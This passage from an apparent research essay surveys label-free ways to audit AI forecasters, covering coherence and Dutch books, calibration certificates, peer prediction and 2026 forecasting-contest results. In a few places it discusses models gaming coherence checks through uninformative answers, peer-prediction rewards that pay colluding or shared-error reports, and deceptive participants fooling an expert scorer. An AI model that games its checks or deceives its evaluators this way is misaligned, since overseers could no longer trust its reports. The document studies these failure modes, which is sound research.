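Incoherence also worsens Brier scores directly. If a forecaster gives both parties in a two-party election a 60% chance, the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whoever wins. At 50% for both, they would add up to 0.50. Joel Predd and colleagues showed in 2009 that moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent set lowers the total Brier penalty whatever happens, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends this to partial corrections. For Mistral Small 3.2, an average profit of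 0.2 implies a guaranteed loss of at least 0.003 per question, which is a noticeable part of a range of only 0.019. On questions where the models' knowledge differs widely, this direct effect would matter less and the correlation could be weaker.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about something nobody can check yet, a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.007 to 0.008, compared with 0.002 for the next day's return. So the model contradicted itself three to four times as much on distant questions, although the possible answers were related in exactly the same way. Adding the irrelevant remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the changes that raised incoherence most, in some cases tenfold.

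### What incoherence proves about calibration

One might expect that a forecaster who contradicts itself every day can't be calibrated. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives a counterexample. In terms of weather, suppose a forecaster answers two questions on each of 100 days, half of them rainy:

| Days | "Will it rain?" | "Will it stay dry?" | Sum |
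|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dry days | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 rainy days | 100% | 50% | 150% |

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain and the chance of staying dry on each of 100 days. The forecaster's chance of rain is always 0% or 100%, and it is right every time. The chance of staying dry is 50% every day, and 50 of the days are dry. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet a bettor could make money from this forecaster every day because the two chances never add up to 100%.

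Kato shows that calibrated answers have to be coherent only on average. In a calibrated set, the average answer equals the event's frequency. The frequencies of rainy and dry days must add up to 100%, so the average answers must too. In the table both averages are 50%, so they pass.

If a system's average probabilities for a type of claim and for its negation don't sum to 100%, some of its answers must be miscalibrated, and one can calculate a minimum error without knowing whether any of the claims are true. Suppose the answers average 80% for the claims and 80% for their negations. If the claims are true with frequency f, the two averages are off by |0.8 − f| and |0.8 − (1 − f)|. These errors sum to at least 0.6 for any f, so the average calibration error over the two questions is at least 0.3.

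Kato's method can also find errors that don't show up in the averages. Suppose the example had two more kinds of day, so that the pairs of answers were (0%, 50%), (100%, 50%), (0%, 75%) and (100%, 25%), each on a quarter of the days. The averages would still be 50% and 50%. But if the rain forecasts are right, every day with answers of 0% and 75% stays dry, so the 75% should have been 100%, and likewise the 25% should have been 0%. One of the two questions is therefore off by 25 points on half the days, which gives an average error of 0.25 × ½ × ½ = 1/16. Kato proves that no other pattern of weather would make the average calibration error smaller, so 1/16 is the most error that anyone can prove from the answers alone.

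An auditor who instead averaged each day's distance from coherence would get 3/16, three times the provable calibration error. That figure applies only to a stricter kind of calibration, in which the forecasts must match the frequencies among days that received the same pair of answers.

Small changes in the answers can change this exact bound a lot. In the first weather example, the bound is zero. Suppose the forecaster instead gives 49% for "stay dry" on the dry days and 51% on the rainy days. If the rain forecasts are right, the 49% claims always come true and the 51% claims never do. The bound jumps to 0.255, although no answer has moved by more than one point. Kato therefore limits how quickly a bettor's stakes can change as the stated probability changes. With the setting he uses for one of his datasets, the bound in this example is only about 0.005, but it changes smoothly as the answers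 change.

Kato applied the smoother bound to four text classifiers in a preregistered study. The models read news stories from 4 categories or encyclopedia entries from 14, and answered questions such as whether a text was about sport and whether it was not. Each stream had 2,000 to 10,000 texts. Kato calls the resulting lower bounds "certificates".

| Model | News stories | Encyclopedia entries |
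|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | not tested |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates were positive, which shows with 95% joint confidence that each model was miscalibrated on its set of questions, provided the texts were independent draws from the same source. Jev had no certificate for the encyclopedia entries because it didn't meet the criterion Kato had set for continuing past a pilot. Kato also used the correct categories to estimate the actual calibration error, and each certificate was between about half and nine-tenths of that estimate. So the method can detect much of a model's calibration error without any answers, at least on simple classification tasks with thousands of similar items.

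This is harder to apply to a forecast about colds. A certificate covers a whole set of questions and doesn't identify which answer is wrong. If "colds will halve" and "colds won't halve" get 80% each, either number could be correct. No label-free method can refute an answer to a single question unless the question concerns something certain or impossible. Kato's bound is zero for the 7% on its own.

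A bound of zero means that the answers don't refute calibration, and Kato warns against reading it as evidence that a model is calibrated. If a system gives 7% to a halving and 93% to no halving, its answers are coherent, but so are 40% and 60%, and at most one of these pairs can be right. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and who is therefore never inconsistent but wrong about every stock.

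### Training a model to be coherent

Models can easily be trained to be coherent because the training doesn't require known answers. So far, the results on whether this training also improves accuracy are discouraging.

Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by prompting it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and failures on Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

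Paleka and colleagues built a system that prompts GPT-4o-mini with several related questions, adjusts the answers until they are consistent with one another, and reports the adjusted forecast. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the kinds of check used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other kinds and were no more accurate.

This is consistent with the proof that making answers coherent always lowers the total Brier penalty, because the proof covers the related questions together, not the one a user asked. For the system that gave 7% to a halving of colds and 83% to no halving, the nearest coherent answers are 12% and 88%. If colds don't halve, the penalty for the second answer falls from 0.029 to 0.014, which lowers the total, but the penalty for the first answer, the one the user wanted, rises from 0.005 to 0.014.

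Correcting incoherence can also damage calibration. In Kato's weather example, the nearest coherent answers are 25% rain and 75% dry on the dry days, and the reverse on the rainy days. The average Brier score improves from 0.125 to 0.0625, but the answers to both questions go from perfectly calibrated to off by 25 points.

Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a simulated bettor who profits from their contradictions. This reduced the bettor's profit on negations about a hundredfold, but in half of the training runs the model's answers became uninformative. Adding a term that rewards calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy, but calibration can be rewarded only on claims with known answers. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had almost no incoherence left, but it was also close to maximum confidence on most questions. A model that always assigns 100% to either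 a claim or its negation, and 0% to the other, is coherent even when it is wrong.

Training for accuracy seems to work better. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model's violations on the checks from Paleka and colleagues fell, even though the training didn't target coherence.

These results suggest that the link between coherence and accuracy could weaken once developers start training for coherence. At present, a coherent model is probably coherent because of its general ability, which also makes it more accurate. Training directly for coherence can improve it without improving accuracy. For example, a model that assigns 50% to every statement passes the tests for negation and rewording, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model in training could exploit such shortcuts. An evaluator could guard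 against this by keeping some kinds of coherence check out of training. Coherence on one kind of check has so far transferred poorly to other kinds, so the hidden checks would probably still detect a model that had learned only to pass the others.

Dragonevskiy also offers a reason that ordinary training leaves models incoherent. Suppose half the texts in a training set come from a writer who believes a claim and asserts it, and half from one who denies it. The believer writes formally 80% of the time and the doubter 20%, and both write informally otherwise. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after an informal one. A bettor could buy a $1 bet on the claim at 20 cents, sell it at 80, and gain 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data from the same writers wouldn't help, because each answer correctly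 predicts what someone writing in that style would say.

### Why a reasoner with limited time can't be fully coherent

More computation helps. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many positions, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on new evidence, but improve drastically when they can reason at length and run code. Some of its tests used an invented world of proteins in which the starting probabilities were known, so the model only had to calculate, whereas a forecaster of colds has to judge those probabilities first.

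Asking related questions together can have a similar effect. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence nearly disappeared. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. A model that sees all the questions at once can use arithmetic to make its numbers add up without judging the stock any better, so asking the questions in separate conversations is a more demanding test.

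In practice, no amount of computing power makes a system coherent about everything. Ten unrelated yes-or-no claims can turn out in 1,024 ways, and a hundred in about 10³⁰. The linear program has to include every combination that logic allows. Some sets of claims have shortcuts, but Dragonevskiy notes that checking coherence in general is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

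Testing only small groups of claims is faster but can miss inconsistencies. Suppose three candidates are running and a forecaster gives each of them a 40% chance of winning. Any two of these answers are coherent, because they leave 20% for the third candidate. The inconsistency shows up only when all three are tested together, because they add up to 120%.

Mathematics is also difficult for coherence tests. As with the long proof discussed earlier, fully coherent estimates must be 0% or 100% for any claim that can be proved or refuted. But someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π can sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7.

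In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a weaker standard than requiring that no Dutch book ever exists. A reasoner assigns prices to mathematical statements and revises them every day as a slow but reliable process proves more theorems. Traders bet against these prices. The standard requires that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders may profit from the reasoner's mistakes for a while, but the reasoner must eventually correct any pattern of mistakes that an efficient strategy could keep exploiting.

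Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a computer program can meet this standard, though theirs is far too slow for practical use. Its probabilities become coherent in the limit. For each distant digit of π, it learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10% long before it could calculate the digit, unless some efficient method predicts it better. This is a precise sense in which a reasoner can be sensible about questions it has no time to settle. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, with no indication of how long that is. At any given time, the program's probabilities may still contradict each other, and a finite set of forecasts, such as those for 2040, could come before it has corrected the contradictions.

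## Checking one forecaster against another

A coherent forecaster can still be wrong. Comparing it with a second forecaster can reveal errors that no test of its own answers would find, and this doesn't require known outcomes either. A single disagreement proves little. If one system gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 and another gives 30%, they may have read different evidence, and each may still be calibrated over its own record. But if both are calibrated on the same large set of events, their average forecasts must match, because each average should equal the share of those events that happen. If the averages differ, at least one forecaster is miscalibrated.

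### Two debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models, all now old, argue against one another in 60 debates on six policy questions. After an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should sum to 100%, an average of 50% per debater. An average above 50% over many debates shows overconfidence, without anyone having to judge who argued better.

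The models' average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones, even though they had read more of the case against them by then. The two sides' final estimates summed to about 167% on average. In 61.7% of debates, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning.

Prasad and Nguyen call such a pair of claims mathematically impossible, which is too strong for a single debate, because each model wrote its latest speech without seeing its opponent's and so the two had slightly different information. For example, both debaters might say 75% in a third of debates, with each winning half of these. In another third, one says 75%, the other says 0%, and the first wins. In the remaining third, the roles are reversed. Each debater then wins exactly three-quarters of the debates it rated at 75%, so both are calibrated. But calibrated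 debaters can make such a pair of claims in at most a third of debates, and 61.7% is far above that.

The excess doesn't show which debater is overconfident, since a strong debater's 73% confidence might be accurate. So Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself, which makes 50% the right average for every model. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% during the debates. When they told the models in the prompt that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% and ended at 57.1%.

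The prompts asked models to think of their confidence as a bet in dollars, so some of the numbers may have been stakes rather than probabilities. The experimenters also assigned every model a side to defend. A model that makes a neutral forecast about colds has no side to defend, so it could be much less overconfident.

### When two sets of forecasts can't both be calibrated

We know in advance what the average forecast should be for a debate between copies of a model, but not for most other events. Even without knowing it, we can check whether two forecasters contradict each other. Kong and colleagues call two forecasters mutually calibrated if some possible pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated at once.

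In one example, two systems forecast whether an investment will double in value. The first gives 10% in half the cases and 70% in the other half, which averages 40%. The second, used as the reference, always gives 50%. Both averages can't be right, because they cover the same cases. A bettor could buy tickets that pay $1 if an investment doubles at the first system's prices and sell them to the reference for 50 cents each. The bettor would gain 40 cents per ticket in half the cases and lose 20 cents in the other half, for an average profit of 10 cents whatever the investments do. Each forecaster is coherent on its own, so the bettor could not guarantee a profit (make a Dutch book) against either one alone.

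If we know that the reference is calibrated, we can also correct the other system. Kong and colleagues do this by projection, which means changing the forecasts as little as possible until they are compatible with the reference. Under the Brier score, the smallest change here adds 10 points to each forecast, giving 20% and 80%. If f is the share of investments that double, the Brier score improves by

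0.2f − 0.09,

which is 0.01 when f is 50%, however the doublings fall between the two groups.

The corrected forecasts can still be badly wrong. If investments double half the time in both groups, the forecasts of 20% and 80% are each off by 30 percentage points. If the first system had forecast 30% and 70%, its average would have matched the reference, so the method would have left those forecasts unchanged.

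Kong and colleagues tested the method on three families of models with 8 billion parameters. The reference was the base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Base models are often less accurate than assistants but better calibrated. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on two multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Test | Reference | Assistant before | Assistant after |
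|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Ministral 3 | MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 | CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 | CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Ministral 3 | CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

The correction cut the assistants' ECE by more than 40% in every case and left their accuracy almost unchanged. Temperature scaling, which needs known answers, did better in three of the six comparisons and worse in the rest. A dummy reference that spread its probability evenly over shuffled options helped much less, so the base models contributed real information.

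The correction uses no answers, but it assumes that the reference is calibrated on the questions at hand. In the investment example, the correction helps only if more than 45% of the investments double. If 40% do, the original average was right, and following the reference makes the Brier score 0.01 worse. Kong and colleagues prove that a slightly miscalibrated reference can still help, but the guaranteed improvement shrinks to nothing as the reference's error grows. They suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to choose a reference.

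For questions nobody can check, no such set exists. Users have to assume that the reference is calibrated on those questions, which is much the same assumption they wanted to avoid making about the original system. A base model probably does well on exam questions partly because the texts it learned from usually contain the right answer. Where most texts repeat a mistake, the base model would tend to repeat it too, and projection would move the assistant towards the mistake.

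### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Peer prediction is meant to give forecasters a reason to be honest when there is no outcome to score. It rewards each forecaster according to how their report relates to other people's reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published an early version in 2005.

Suppose two reviewers examine software patches, half of which are secure. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A reviewer who thinks a patch is secure should assign a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% to the other reviewer thinking so too. A reviewer who thinks it is insecure should assign a probability of 32% to the other thinking it is secure. The mechanism converts each report into one of these two probabilities, then gives that probability a Brier penalty using the other reviewer's report as the outcome.

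If the other reviewer is honest, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218. A false report raises that penalty by (0.68 − 0.32)² = 0.130. Neither reviewer can gain by lying while the other is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium. This is the usual guarantee of proper scoring rules, with the other reviewer's report in place of the truth.

Unfortunately, honesty isn't the only equilibrium:

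| What both reviewers do | Expected penalty | What their reports reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.218 | What each one thinks |
| Always say "secure" | 0.102 | Nothing |
| Say the opposite of what they think | 0.218 | What each one thinks, if the reader knows to reverse it |

If one reviewer always says "secure", the other gets a penalty of 0.102 for saying "secure" and 0.462 for saying "insecure", regardless of the patch. Both reviewers always saying "secure" is therefore an uninformative equilibrium, and in this example it scores better than honest reporting.

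This mechanism also requires the organiser to know the 50% and the 80%. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not. Every respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Besides a score for the accuracy of that prediction, a respondent earns

log(share of the group giving the same answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers therefore score well when they are more common than the group predicted.

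The truth serum can reward an honest minority when a payment for agreement would not. Suppose 10% of patches are insecure, and a large group of reviewers are each right 80% of the time. A reviewer who finds a flaw should put the chance that the patch is insecure at 31%, and should expect 38% of the others to report a flaw. If the organiser paid for agreement, this reviewer would do better to say "secure". Under the truth serum, if the others are honest, the reviewer's expected score is 0.13 for saying "insecure" and −0.31 for saying "secure". Reviewers who found no flaw predict that only 22% will report one, so if the patch is insecure, the 80% who do are surprisingly common. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the ratio of actual to predicted frequency is 1 and everyone earns zero.

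In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, skilled forecasters in two groups try to predict the median probability given by the other group. The hope is that a forecaster's honest estimate is the best guide to that median.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that scores people against the last forecaster. Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every turn the market ends with a fixed probability, such as 5%, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The market pays most forecasters according to how much closer they came to the final forecast than the person before them did. The last few get a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen the most information, so that forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth.

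If a forecaster raises the forecast from 20% to 40% and the final forecast is 50%, their logarithmic score is 0.20. If the final forecast is 20%, their score is −0.09. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, all scores are zero because nobody improves on it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, start from the same prior probabilities, and have information that is independent given the truth. They also note that practical tests of such mechanisms have been limited, with mixed results.

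### Peer prediction among language models

Some researchers now use peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) bases its reward on a table of how often each pair of answers occurs across many questions. In the first example, the two honest reviewers both say "secure" on 34% of patches and both say "insecure" on another 34%, while each mixed pair occurs on 16%. The determinant of this table is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If one reviewer always says "secure", the determinant is zero. The expected reward grows with the square of the determinant, and the paper proves that honest answers receive the highest expected reward when the other reviewers are honest, although consistently relabelling the answers gives the same reward.

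Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, measure how much one model's answer helps a separate model, which they call the expert, predict another model's answer. The score is

log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer).

The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but not the other way round. Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then recovered most of the lost accuracy by training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. The scores came from an expert model with only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

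The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The scores were thus most useful in mathematics, where people can often check answers by other means. When Qiu and colleagues told two or three of four participants to deceive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave higher scores to the deceptive answers. A much smaller expert was less susceptible to the deception. Their theorems cover a single participant who deviates while the others are honest, not a group that deceives together.

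Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to make a small model less inclined to agree with the user. For each true-or-false question, they drew 64 responses from the model and treated them as the group. Training reduced the share of answers the model changed when the prompt included a user's opinion from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy on those prompts from 80% to 93%. There were only 100 test questions and one training run per set-up, but the improvement is large.

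Here the 64 responses all come from the same model. As Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge, their method elicits the model's beliefs, which may be false. If the model has learned a misconception, most of the responses are likely to share it, as happened with some of the trivia errors Meyer and colleagues examined.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several models should help if their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for this independence using answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Errors were more alike when the models came from the same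 company, and also when both were more accurate, even if they had different developers and designs.

Even independent people would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Their agreement would still be misleading, because the same tempting option influenced them all. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because errors they shared with it were marked correct.

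*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three forecasters all give an event 20% and it happens, all three miss by 80 points, even if 20% was the best possible forecast. A fair comparison with people would therefore use the same questions.

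Still, combining the models gains little when their errors are this correlated. If three forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.77, their average has (1 + 2 × 0.77) ÷ 3 = 85% of the squared error of a single forecast. At a correlation of 0.2, it would have 47%.

Majority votes among models can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't reliably show which one. Letting models talk to one another doesn't reliably fix this. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some groups of small models reach confident agreement on false claims.

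Agreement between models is more useful when their wrong answers tend to differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had a panel of four models from different companies solve each problem separately. On 30 competition maths problems, the panel's favoured answer was right 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote among repeated answers from one model. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on those problems, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question.

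Liu derives a formula for how often all M models agree on the same wrong answer:

s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) ÷ (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1.

Here a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model picks the most tempting wrong answer when it errs. Suppose four models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Each question has only one wrong answer, so s = 1. If the models' errors are independent, all four are wrong together on 0.16% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 7%. Many forecasting questions are yes-or-no, so models that get one wrong all give the same wrong answer, whereas their wrong answers to a maths problem can differ.

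### When everyone shares the error

Suppose two models have both learned to report what a human reviewer would say about a patch. If they predict the reviewer perfectly, their reports always match but add no information about security beyond the reviewer's opinion. They still score better than the honest reviewers. With half the reports "secure" and half "insecure", the determinant in the peer elicitation game rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The reward grows with the square of the determinant, so it is nearly eight times as high. Under the 2005 mechanism, the penalty falls from 0.218 to 0.102.

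The problem remains even if the reports don't match perfectly. If each model predicts the reviewer's opinion with its own independent mistakes, the reports are independent given that opinion. The truth serum and the self-resolving market can then reward honest reports about the reviewer's opinion exactly as they would reward honest reports about security. Their theorems assume that the reports depend on some shared fact, but cannot guarantee that it is the fact the user asked about.

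Mutual calibration has the same limit. If two models give every patch a 90% chance of being secure, the test finds no conflict even if only 30% are secure, because some pattern of outcomes would make both models calibrated. Two debaters can also pass the test by sharing a mistake. If both think that judges always prefer the longer speech, they can put their chances of winning at 90% and 10%, which sum to 100%, even if the judges ignore length.

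All these tests use only what the forecasters report, so they can't distinguish forecasters who are right from forecasters who share an error if both would report the same thing. The three forecasts for colds, for example, would be just as close if all three forecasters had underestimated the same future vaccine.

Forecasters that work from different evidence are less likely to share an error. For instance, someone could compare language models' forecasts for hundreds of diseases with those of a statistical model fitted only to hospital records. If the average forecasts differed clearly, at least one forecaster would be miscalibrated. Deciding which to correct would again require a track record on questions with known answers.

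## The record of AI forecasts that have resolved

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that nobody can answer yet. In January 2026 nobody knew how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, but by May anyone could look it up. A model that answered in January can't have memorised the number, and copying a reviewer's opinion wouldn't have helped much because the reviewer was also guessing. As long as the forecasts don't affect the outcomes, comparing them with the results is the cleanest check available on whether a system's probabilities match what happens.

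The record of resolved forecasts checks AI estimates only on questions that someone thought worth asking and that resolved clearly within months. The forecast about colds in 2040 meets only the first of these conditions.

### How the contests work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which issues 500 questions a round. A program generates half of them from templates and public data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that forecasters see the market's probability for these questions from ten days before their forecasts are due.

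ForecastBench subtracts a measure of difficulty from each Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the due date. If the market price is 80%, a forecaster predicts 90%, and the event happens, the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market.

FutureEval is a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In spring 2026 it released a question every two hours, and bots had an hour and a half to answer each one. Metaculus drew 100 of the questions at random for ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", who had three days for each and could discuss them. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 100 questions it shared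 with the Pros.

The teams' head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for what happened),

averaged over questions. At −20, the bots typically give the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros give it, for example 57% where the Pros say 70%.

Metaculus had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in the spring bot tournament. About one question in eleven therefore produced no usable outcome, even though experienced question writers were asking about only the next few months.

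The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots. Each season has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, and lasts about four months. Whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest earns the most points.

### The results in 2026

Until mid-2025, the Pros usually beat the bots comfortably. The table gives the bot team's score against them, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval |
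|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer figures, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The result is no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove the teams are equal. The rough interval in the table, calculated from the p-value, is consistent with a modest lead for either team.

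The summer result applies only to the ten best of 274 bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so only a few AI forecasters match professionals. Four of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

In September, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. An *Economist* article carried by the Hindustan Times reports that bots also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and that one man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours. The article adds that the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. With about fifty questions and so many entrants, any season's winner has probably also been lucky. Robert de Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future (2026) that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head competitions.

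ForecastBench results support the same conclusion. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model. By July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute) reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the difference between superforecasters and the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, was 0.41.

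The humans in that comparison made their forecasts two years earlier. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the comparison assumes that the difficulty adjustment puts both sets on the same scale. Dominus tested part of this assumption by reweighting the questions to allow for how uncertain the market was about them, and the superforecasters' score barely changed.

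Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and update them in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### The price in the prompt

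A forecaster who sees a market price can do well by repeating it. ForecastBench scores forecasts on a 0-to-100 index, where always saying 50% scores 50. Dominus calculates that copying the market price would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which answer without extra tools, scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, which is barely better than always saying 50%.

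Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse and none was reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Others had already singled out both, so it is reasonable to test them separately, and in those tests each has a small but statistically significant advantage.

A system that stays close to the market price inherits the market's calibration. There is no market on colds in 2040, so the system would have no price to follow. The leading systems search for evidence and may do much better than the baseline models when there is no price, but their scores on market questions don't measure that.

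Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system did as well as the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions. According to its written explanation for one meeting, the system "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, the market put the chance of a cut in the low 90s and the system's forecast fluctuated below 90%, while the superforecasters stayed at 100% and were right. But a single correct 100% forecast is weak evidence of better judgment, because a reckless forecaster would have been right too.

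FutureEval is a better guide here because the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. But a bot that searches the web could still find prediction-market prices for similar questions.

### From accuracy to calibration

These contests reward accuracy, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster that always gives 80% to the outcome it favours and is right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.16. So does one that always gives 100% and is right 84% of the time. The two would tie on a leaderboard, although the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 16 percentage points. A bot's parity with the Pros therefore doesn't show that outcomes it gives a 95% chance happen 95% of the time.

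The published calibration records are less encouraging than the accuracy scores. Eternis's forecasting model, discussed earlier, was clearly overconfident. De Neufville, who thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance, also says they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

Bot makers correct for this. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winners average several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. These limits make sense under a logarithmic score. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 points if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only if such forecasts are right more than about 99.6% of the time.

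A bot whose forecasts never go below 1% can't report a risk of 1 in 10,000, however good its reasoning is. An adjustment fitted to last season's questions may also be wrong for other kinds of question. A user who asks about 2040, for example, gets a probability adjusted with data from questions about events only a few months away.

Checking calibration directly takes more questions than one might expect. Suppose a system claims 95% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. An auditor wants at most a 5% risk of accusing a system that really is right 95% of the time, and an 80% chance of catching this one. By the usual approximation, the number of resolved claims needed is

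[(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 150.

In 150 claims made with about 95% confidence, the auditor would expect 7 or 8 mistakes from a well-calibrated system and 15 from the overconfident system. If a system is that confident on one question in five, the auditor needs about 750 questions to collect 150 such claims. The spring comparison between bots and Pros had 99 questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no.

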